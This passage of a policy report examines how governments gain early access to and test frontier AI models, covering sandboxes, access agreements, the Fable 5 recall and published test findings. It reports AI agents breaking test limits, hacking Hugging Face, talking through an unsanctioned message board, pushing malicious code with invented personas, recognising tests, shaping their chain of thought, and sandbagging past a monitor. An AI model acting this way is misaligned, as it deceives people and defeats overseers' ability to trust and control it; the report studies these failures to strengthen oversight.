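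The World Bank takes these figures from a CFPB report of August 2019 but does not say who calculated them. It describes the CFPB putting the same loan application through both kinds of model, but it also says that Upstart supplied the CFPB with simulations under the terms of the letter, so the figures may well be the company's own. The World Bank also does not say who built the traditional model used for comparison, and a weak one would make Upstart's look better. If Upstart did the calculations, the CFPB and then the World Bank lent their authority to a company's claim about its own product, possibly without checking it.

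Even if the figures are correct, they don't show whether the model is biased. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. A traditional model approves 50 from one group and 40 from the other, while a new model approves 65 and 49. Total approvals rise from 90 to 114, an increase of 27%, but the gap between the groups widens from 10 percentage points to 16. To judge discrimination, a regulator would need the results for each group and would have to check whether applicants who were equally likely to repay had the same chance of a loan.

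The Upstart case also shows how a company's framing can shape a regulator's view of risk. The CFPB had reason to worry about unequal treatment, but the headline figures measured access to credit, on which Upstart's model did well. Both concerns are legitimate, but good results on access can distract a regulator from unequal treatment.

### Sandboxes for AI

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The EU has postponed the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027, so there is little experience to judge yet. In a sandbox, a company and a national authority will agree on a plan for developing and testing an AI system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The authority will supervise the work and give guidance, and must step in if it finds serious risks that the company can't reduce. A company that follows the plan and the guidance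 in good faith won't face fines under the Act but will still be liable for harm to other people.

Afterwards the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what both learned. The company can use the report to help show that its system complies with the Act, and the bodies that check compliance must take it positively into account. In Britain, entering the sandbox informally improved a firm's reputation, but the EU's exit report has legal weight, so it is more important that the authority's staff can write an unfavourable one.

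The Act does more than the FCA did to spread what regulators learn. National authorities have to report every year on their sandboxes, including incidents and lessons, and publish at least a summary. But an individual exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. Companies whose tests went badly will have the least reason to agree, although other firms and regulators could learn the most from their reports. Fahy's interviewees complained of the same problem in the British sandbox, where a firm that failed didn't have to explain publicly what had gone wrong.

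The FCA has set up its own schemes for AI in finance. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms data and AI tools for early experiments, and accepted 17% of its 132 applications in 2025. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use an AI system in the market. Firms also test AI in the original sandbox. One recent participant, Count Finance, tested an app that gives savings and investment advice without a human adviser.

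The FCA says the Count Finance trial let it explore the risks of automated advice and the safeguards against them. It does not say which risks it found, or how often the app gave bad advice. Its 2017 report had also left out how often human advisers corrected the software they were checking, which would have been a simple measure of the software's reliability. The public and other regulators would learn far more about automated advice from such figures for several firms than from a description of the trial.

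### From start-ups to frontier developers

In 2025, 87% of applicants to the FCA's sandbox and its advice service were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. They needed the FCA's permission to do business and often needed help understanding its rules, so they had good reasons to answer its questions. Even so, the FCA sometimes struggled to provide enough expertise. Some of Fahy's interviewees said later groups of firms dealt with more junior officers, who knew less about the law and had less authority to make decisions.

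A frontier AI developer, by contrast, can spend more on training one model than many regulators spend in a year, has its own lawyers to interpret the rules, and needs no licence from AISI or CAISI. A government therefore has much less to offer it in return for information, which also complicates agreements on early access to frontier models.

The large banks and insurers that joined the British sandbox are a closer comparison to frontier AI developers than the start-ups are. They had made 29 applications by 2019. Many of them needed no special permission, but they told the FCA that taking part had sped up their internal approval of new products. The FCA's involvement may have sped up approval by improving the tests. Managers may also have felt safer approving something that the regulator was already watching, in which case the reassurance that worried Brown and Piroska also affected people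 inside the company.

The safeguards don't transfer easily either. The FCA could limit the number of customers and make firms promise refunds, because the main danger was that people would lose money. A frontier model can do harm before it has any customers, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. A trial with selected volunteers would also reveal little about deliberate misuse, since someone planning an attack is unlikely to join a supervised test.

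A trial could show more about a product built on a frontier model. If a bank tried out a lending tool, for instance, the regulator could see how often staff overruled it and whether customers understood its decisions. As with the MCAS redesign, the regulator would also need to hear about later changes, here to the underlying model. The bank may not know about them, so the regulator would have to get the information from the developer, which might not be part of the sandbox.

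## Agreements that give governments early access to AI models

Frontier developers do not need a licence from AISI or CAISI, so governments have had to ask them for early access to their models. The US government does this through written agreements, which NIST has announced in short press releases that omit most of the terms affecting a tester's independence.

### The terms

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to "major new models" before and after release, work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes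 the memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could presumably have stopped sharing models without breaking any law.

After the institute became CAISI, it renegotiated both agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST did not say which of the older terms had changed, but the emphasis of its announcements shifted from safety research across "a range of risk areas" in 2024 to national security, classified testing and "the state of international AI competition" in 2026. The government had changed its view of which harms mattered most, and nothing in the announcements suggests that a developer prompted the change.

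President Trump added a third set of terms on 2 June 2026 with an executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

| Question | 2024 memoranda | May 2026 agreements | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model version and the tests? | Not announced | Not announced | Officials develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the NSA director decides which models count |
| How long do testers get? | Not announced | Not announced | Up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners" |
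| Do developers remove safeguards? | Not announced | "Frequently" | Not specified |
| Who may publish the results? | Not announced | Not announced | Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and nondisclosure rules cover the access |
| Can either side leave? | Not legally binding | Voluntary, with no exit terms announced | Voluntary |

The missing terms could determine how much a test reveals. A developer that chooses the version might hand over a model that differs from the one it later sells. A tester who finds no dangerous ability in three days has also learned less than one who finds none in three weeks.

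Government testers can best measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, but they need the safeguards on to find out how easily a criminal could get round them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government partners early access to both its models and their safeguards. The promise covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, but Anthropic did not say who would decide which models qualify.

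Anthropic also offered technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators, computing power for their tests, and evaluations and tools that officials could use on other companies' models. This help would probably improve the tests, but the evaluators would also adopt more of Anthropic's methods, including any mistakes in them. As a precaution, evaluators could design some tests without any developer's help and keep them secret.

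Britain relies on goodwill too. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were sharing models with testers in both countries although no regulation required it. AISI's access also depends on the American government. AISI lost early access for 17 days when the White House asked labs to hold new models back, and it may face longer interruptions. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the White House's new testing framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

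The European Commission has had to negotiate for access even though it has legal powers over AI models. On 1 June 2026 it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities that had launched in April, according to PPC Land. The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against such developers were not due to begin until August.

### CAISI's two jobs

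The commerce secretary has made CAISI the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing, joint research and best practice. The office that examines a company's models therefore also has to keep the company cooperative. Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI's evaluations are not independent of industry influence, even if they are rigorous on security.

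Case managers at the FDIC had a similar combination of duties, and some examiners said the case managers had deleted findings. There is no comparable evidence about CAISI. A single point of contact does have advantages. The FAA misunderstood MCAS partly because different offices each held some of the information. CAISI could keep those advantages by giving the two jobs to different people, so that whoever manages the relationship with a company can't edit the report on its model.

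Publishing the reports would let outsiders check for this kind of influence, but in June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing them. Gizmodo, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) raised the reports with Cairncross and the president's science adviser.

CAISI later published some work, and NIST's list of its publications includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models released that summer. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI needed no company's permission to test them or publish what it found. Outsiders most need its reports on the American models it tests under agreement, because they can't repeat a test on an unreleased model.

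### The June order and the recall of Fable 5

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, was signed on 2 June, after Anthropic announced in April what Mythos could do. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". A developer could ask whether its model was capable enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two would together choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model next.

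The period lasts at most 30 days and ends when the trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does, though news reports often described it as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. Because coverage depends on hacking ability, the framework would miss a model that was dangerous only because of the biological information it could provide.

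The order also disclaimed any intention to create a licensing requirement. Ten days later the government forced a company to withdraw two models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

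On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department did not explain the security concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic later said that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

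Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

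The government had not simply absorbed Anthropic's view, since it had reached a conclusion that Anthropic did not welcome, apparently on evidence from another company. It is harder to tell whether the government judged the risk well. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, other officials either disagreed with the government's own evaluators or didn't consult them. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and CAISI has published no report on the safeguards that would confirm it.

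The two sides may also have applied different standards. Anthropic judged the bypass by its marginal risk, or what it added to the abilities of models already on sale. Officials may have thought any bypass was unacceptable in a model this capable, but they did not publish a standard. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The first criterion in Anthropic's proposal is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools. A government that adopted the scale would accept much of Anthropic's side of the argument.

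The legal basis for the recall was weak. The Commerce Department used a rule that lets it confidentially tell a single company that an export needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the rule applies, because users receive the model's answers, not the model itself. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also cited a provision about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet its order covered nearly all foreigners. Read literally, the order included the British staff of AISI, which had just helped test the safeguards.

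On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the administration reportedly approved a general release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both concluded that the voluntary programme had become a licensing system in practice, although the two think tanks are usually on different sides of American politics.

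Officials finalised the framework in early August and invited companies to the White House to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They gave no details then, and the White House has refused to publish the text. In October Conner was still asking which models it covered and who had been allowed to read it. Because the order told agencies to design the framework with developers, outsiders have particular reason to ask which terms came from the companies, but they can't find out.

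### What a government can do with its findings

The simplest way for a government to use a test result is to tell the developer about the weakness and hope the developer fixes it. Officials can also warn people who might be attacked. The June order set up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs, and directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. If a government learns early what a new model can break into, those organisations have some time to prepare before criminals get a similar model. This is probably the most valuable use of early access that doesn't require the government to disagree with anyone.

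A government that disagrees can ask for a delay, as the US government did with GPT-5.6, or look for a law written for another purpose, as it did with Fable 5. Hatheway had warned in May that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. The consequence that came a month later was very blunt, cutting off users worldwide because of a narrow technique. The Commerce Department found an intermediate measure only afterwards, when it let Mythos 5 return to defenders first. A law could provide such measures in advance, for instance by letting officials restrict a model to certain customers or set a deadline for repairing a safeguard.

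### What the law makes developers disclose

Kwon and Casper compared the main disclosure laws as they stood in January 2026.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular documents | A detailed report on each model placed on the market; for internal models, mainly the company's general safety framework | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
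| Changes to a model | A new assessment if capabilities change materially, but the developer decides what is material | No rule on which changes need reporting between summaries | No rule on which changes need reporting between summaries |
| Incidents | Serious incidents at any point in a model's life | Usually within 15 days | Usually within 72 hours |

Officials can learn from New York's register which large developers exist, but not which models those developers run internally. California has no register, but its law, unlike New York's act, protects certain employees who report dangers. Boeing's engineers kept quiet even though they formally represented the FAA, so California's protection may matter more than a shorter deadline. Both states' rules on internal models also depend on words the laws do not define, such as "extensively".

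Neither state's reports come with the underlying test data or access to the model. State regulators therefore have only the developer's summary to read, despite their legal powers, while evaluators without such powers may be allowed to test the model with its safeguards off. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the Commission demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. A US federal bill would let regulators ask for code, data and the model, but Kwon and Casper found that it had no means of enforcement for models used only inside a company.

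### When governments hear of trouble

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. A government with an agreement to see models shortly before release would not necessarily have learned of this, because it happened while the company was still testing. On 4 September, the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee wrote to the minister to ask about reporting rules and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), described the incident as "widely reported". More than a month after the break-in, her committee, which scrutinises British AI policy, didn't know whether anyone had been obliged to tell the government.

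An agent could also misuse a government's own website without officials realising. Suppose an agent that a developer is testing sends a false tip through a police force's online form. The police would receive the tip straight away, but only the developer's records could show that an AI model had written it.

A stricter reporting deadline might not help much, because a developer can't report an incident that it hasn't noticed. For actions like these, a government would do better to require developers to log what their agents do on the internet and check the logs promptly. AISI discovered the unsanctioned actions in its own cyber test in July because its security team noticed unusual data transfers.

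California's law might not apply to such a case anyway, because it defines a critical safety incident largely in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. A false tip that nobody acted on would probably not qualify, and the attack on Hugging Face might not either. Officials would still want to hear about both, because an agent that ignores its limits in a harmless case could do so in a dangerous one. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

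### Voluntary or compulsory

Voluntary access has been quick to arrange. CAISI carried out more than 40 evaluations without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The James Madison Institute argues that developers could use existing arrangements to share any model with new capabilities a few weeks before release, and that a compulsory checkpoint would eventually become a political weapon.

Early access agreements have also given testers a closer look at models than the state laws do. But this is a weakness of those particular laws, since a legislature could require developers to provide the model as well as documents about it.

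A better argument for the voluntary approach is that it encourages candour, since a law that compels a company to produce documents can't make an engineer mention a worry that nobody has written down. Firms in the British sandbox became more open with the FCA after a good experience with a case officer. The recall of Fable 5 may have damaged such trust, because a developer that finds a jailbreak now has to consider that it could lose the product if it tells the government. Anthropic responded to the recall by promising more access than before. That might be a sign that pressure works, though the promise wasn't really voluntary, because the company's best models had just been switched off.

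Voluntary schemes also leave gaps, because a company can sign a commitment and still decide for itself what counts as keeping it. Hersey reported concerns in 2025 that the way Google DeepMind released new models broke its safety commitments, and saw the companies' enthusiasm for voluntary testing as partly an effort to avoid strict rules. Six American companies signed a further set of voluntary commitments at the White House in September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

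*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order had most of the structure a good system would need, but was wrong to leave it voluntary. Anthropic wrote on the night of the recall that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic has an interest in rules that would bind its competitors equally, but it had also just been through a recall without such a process.

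Officials might abuse a compulsory system, but the present one carries at least as much risk of abuse. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the June order for relying on broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking. The government then recalled a product by confidential letter and adopted a framework that it won't publish. A statute could at least require the government to give reasons, which a court could review.

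A law could require developers to give an evaluator access to each major model without creating a power to block releases. The evaluator would have each model for a fixed period, with and without safeguards, and could publish its conclusions after removing anything dangerous. Companies would still decide when to release their models, so politicians would have less power to abuse. Engineers and officials could still talk informally, as bankers do with examiners who have the power to demand their records. The most important change for the evaluator's independence is that a developer could no longer withdraw access because it disliked the findings.

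## What government tests of AI models have found

Early access to a model is useful to officials only if they learn something from their tests that the developer hadn't told them. CAISI and AISI jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, but both are long obsolete. The cases from 2025 and 2026 are more informative.

### Holes in the safeguards

In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two that could have let a skilled attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws harmless, but then worked out an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had studied the system before release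 but seems to have found the flaws after the public had started using it.

From May to August that year, AISI tried to bypass the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitored conversations. OpenAI also turned off some defences, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that AISI could test the others separately. The two teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some classifiers. By OpenAI's account, AISI thought that the safeguards were much stronger by the end and that anyone developing a new attack would probably set off enough alarms to get banned.

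Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work by both institutes on the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, and could practise on an unprotected model before moving to better-defended ones. They found several ways past the classifiers, both before and after release. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a simple patch would have left them open to similar attacks. The institutes also told Anthropic where it might need more evidence for its assumptions about misuse, but Anthropic did not say which assumptions.

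This work made widely used products safer, and the companies had apparently missed these flaws in their own testing. But the companies welcomed the findings, so they are weak evidence of whether the institutes would insist on a conclusion that a developer disliked. Neither company reported delaying a release.

UK AISI published *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* on the same day as the companies' posts about this work. It contains no findings and refers readers to those posts. AISI wrote that it had two purposes, to help developers improve their security and to help governments understand the risks of AI. The companies' posts explain in some detail how the work helped developers, but hardly mention what governments learned about the risks.

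### How well GPT-5.5 could hack

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both institutes a near-final version and another that was less likely to refuse hacking tasks. It summarised their results in its system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. According to OpenAI, CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on two sets of hacking tests, although experts who tried it saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

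AISI gave GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 five attempts at each of a set of expert-level tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of them at least once and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, though the margins of error overlapped. AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. One imitated a company's network and required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 had never completed it. AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company on its own if it already had a way into the network. GPT-5.5 failed on a second range, which imitated an industrial control system.

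OpenAI had run 15 cyber ranges of its own, and GPT-5.5 passed 14. This sounds far more impressive than one success in ten, but OpenAI counted a range as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. A model that completes a range 10% of the time would pass by that rule with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

so the two results are closer than they look. AISI's figure is also very uncertain, since one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. AISI noted that the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process in each attempt, so a tester with a larger budget would have found it more capable.

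These results broadly confirmed OpenAI's own rating of the model's hacking ability as High, the level below Critical in its safety framework. Officials could use the tests to help place a model on that scale, but not to judge whether OpenAI had put the boundary between High and Critical in the right place.

### A test that reached real people

The AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during a cyber test in July 2026. It attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to push for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

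These actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is large, but the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI's test design also contributed to the behaviour. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' classifiers, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means. AISI did not think this fully explained the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had everything they needed.

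OpenAI (2026) published its own account on 4 August, a day after AISI told it about the actions. The two accounts agree on the main facts but differ in emphasis. AISI wrote that it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. OpenAI stressed that the testers had used reduced safeguards and conditions unlike ordinary use. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to test such agents safely and said it was carrying out its own investigation.

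AISI named both companies in a report like this even though its access to their models depends on their goodwill, which is some evidence of independence. But AISI also had to explain an accident of its own, and it could hardly have done that without saying which models were involved.

Most of the changes that followed were to the testing. The AI Security Institute decided that staff must justify internet access each time and that software should monitor tests as they run. OpenAI promised to review how it handles testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Better containment is sensible, but the review could give OpenAI more say over what testers may test.

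### Zero per cent or 12 per cent

AISI used what it had learned from the incident to design a new test, and OpenAI published the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) when it released the model on 3 September. The test simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The model could not reach any real systems. Astra took actions outside the exercise, such as attacking simulated open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

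OpenAI had built a similar test after its agents hacked Hugging Face. The test gave models extremely hard hacking tasks, with easier targets planted nearby that they had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In its launch announcement, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model and reported that the model had gone beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases.

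Both results can be correct, because the tests gave the model different opportunities to break the rules. OpenAI planted two services inside an exercise, whereas AISI simulated the wider internet and at first didn't make clear whether the model could use it. OpenAI's summary of AISI's work gives no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's test, so Astra could be a great improvement over Sol and still break the rules in about one run in eight. Even so, AISI's result contradicts the impression from the 0% figure that Astra reliably stays within its task.

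To its credit, OpenAI published AISI's finding and the main doubts about it. But the seven-point safety summary at the start of the system card omits the finding, even though one of the points is that Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI described no change to the model or the launch in response to AISI's result. Six days after the release, it added a warning, without saying what prompted it, that finding no failures in these tests does not show a model will be reliable in other settings.

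AISI and OpenAI agreed on a different problem with Astra. OpenAI looks for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. OpenAI found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there. In AISI's own tests, Astra followed instructions about the content of its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, although AISI warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training.

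These results suggest that monitors may miss more, but AISI had not tested whether they did. It had limited time with the model and could not finish testing how well monitors would work when Astra acted as an agent. AISI also found that the service often failed to supply summaries of Astra's reasoning, and that up to 80% were missing in long simulated hacking tasks. AISI had planned to use them to watch its own cyber tests, so its precautions against another accident depended partly on how OpenAI had set up its product.

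### When a model recognises the test

Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, which makes both OpenAI's and AISI's results harder to interpret. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that had access to the model for three days, found such comments in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

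A model that recognises a test might behave better or worse than it would in ordinary use. If it behaves better because its reasoning takes account of a grader, OpenAI's 0% is too low for ordinary use. If it behaves worse because it treats the targets as fake, AISI's 12% is too high. AISI raised the second possibility itself and began further experiments to investigate it. It also noted that in earlier incidents, models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. If models often make this mistake, they are dangerous even if they attack only targets they believe are fake.

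A second tester does not solve this problem. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 2% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises half of all tests. The developer and the government would each find a rate of about 1%, and their agreement would seem to confirm a figure that is half the true rate, as with the correlated errors described earlier.

Tests of dangerous abilities have a related weakness, because a model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it, and a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. The result doesn't show that Astra would do this unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried. An evaluator with less access to the model's reasoning would be even less likely to catch it.

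More realistic tests should help, and developers are better placed to build them. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and simulated Astra doing the next step. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these cases, compared with 0.76% in the original records. The 9.6% is far below Apollo's figures, though OpenAI and Apollo may have counted differently. OpenAI also compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding every task where either model had shown such awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, although the remaining tasks could include some where a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

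Governments have no comparable archive of work done at an AI company. An evaluator could ask to use the developer's archive to make its tests realistic, while choosing the tasks itself and judging the results by its own definition of misbehaviour.

### Borrowed tests

OpenAI found problems with two of the tests it ran on Astra, and a government that used the same tests would have had the same problems. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because the model could have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore made a second version of the test from flaws that became public after the period covered by Astra's training data.

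In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, the name of a setting in the test software revealed how many options were correct. OpenAI found in the transcripts that some unfinished versions of its models had detected this clue. An evaluator who borrowed the test and compared only scores could easily have missed the problem.

Safeguard tests in 2025 relied on the companies' definitions of danger. AISI looked for breaches of OpenAI's own policy on biological misuse, and Anthropic gave the testers its list of prohibited requests and its criteria for judging answers. If a list left out a dangerous kind of request, testers who worked only from that list could report that the safeguards had held. But the companies' documents also let testers concentrate on likely weak points. An evaluator could keep most of this benefit and check for omissions by having some staff write their own list of dangerous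 requests before seeing the documents.

AISI's test of whether Astra stayed within its task shows the value of designing tests independently. AISI based the test on recent incidents, including its own, and the test produced the clearest disagreement with a developer in these cases. This is one example, but it fits the earlier argument for independent checks.

### What the published cases add up to

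| Case | Government's finding compared with the developer's | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, security (CAISI, 2025) | Added two unknown flaws | OpenAI fixed both within one business day |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards (AISI, 2025) | Added more than a dozen reports of weaknesses | OpenAI changed its software, enforcement and classifiers |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, safeguards (both, 2025) | Added several ways past the classifiers | Anthropic patched and redesigned its safeguards |
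| GPT-5.5, hacking ability (both, 2026) | Broadly confirmed OpenAI's assessment | None |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, unsanctioned actions (AISI, 2026) | Added evidence of deception aimed at real people | AISI tightened its testing, and OpenAI promised a review |
| GPT-6 Astra, control over its reasoning (AISI, 2026) | Confirmed a problem OpenAI had found | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, staying within its task (AISI, 2026) | Contradicted the impression left by OpenAI's 0% | None |

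Neither the company nor the evaluator reported in any of these cases that a finding had delayed a release. The US government did restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 and force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but it published no test results to explain either decision.

These cases are a small and probably unrepresentative share of government tests, of which CAISI alone had run more than 40 by May 2026. According to NIST, experts from other parts of government may take part in its evaluations and can do some of the work in classified settings. Most of what the public knows about tests of American models comes from the developers, often in documents published with a launch. If a test had persuaded a company to abandon a model, there would have been no launch document to report it. The published cases may therefore make government testing look less influential than it is.

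Published findings may also make the models look safer than they are. A company has little reason to publicise a weakness that it couldn't fix, and an evaluator might rightly keep the weakness secret to avoid helping attackers. CAISI could reduce this uncertainty without revealing anything dangerous by publishing how many models it had tested, how often it disagreed with the developer and how many releases were delayed as a result.

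### Chinese models that anyone can test

CAISI (2026) estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download), was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI combined results from tests in five subject areas into a single scale, on which an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task, raising a 50% chance to 75%, for example.

CAISI (2026) also assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and compared its own results with the company's claims. Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable as GPT-5.2, an American model from the previous December. CAISI thus largely confirmed Z.ai's claim without relying on the company's cooperation, and could publish its reasons.

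A government can therefore measure a good deal on its own once it has the model. It can test for as long as it likes, and nobody can withdraw its access. But it learns no more than other testers do about the model's training or the company's next model. The findings also come too late to stop a release, and people who have downloaded the model can keep their copies whatever the government finds.

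An evaluator can be independent of the developer without being neutral. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and listed censorship as a shortcoming. Security and censorship might affect a customer's safety, but adoption concerns commercial competition. CAISI has a duty to defend American technology, which gives it an interest in how such comparisons turn out. Readers could better judge its fairness if it published equally detailed reports on American models under the same headings.

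### METR's position

METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, is independent of government and has no duty to promote a country's industry. But Hatheway reports that OpenAI and Anthropic give METR access to models before release, and that AI labs it works with supply computing credits, so it has some of the same reasons as AISI and CAISI to avoid offending a company. METR publishes its findings, which makes it easier for others to notice if it becomes too lenient.

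Limited access can weaken tests by a nonprofit or private firm even when nobody is trying to influence the result. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning but not that of its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not measure how much more often Astra recognised tests than Sol did. It had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead.

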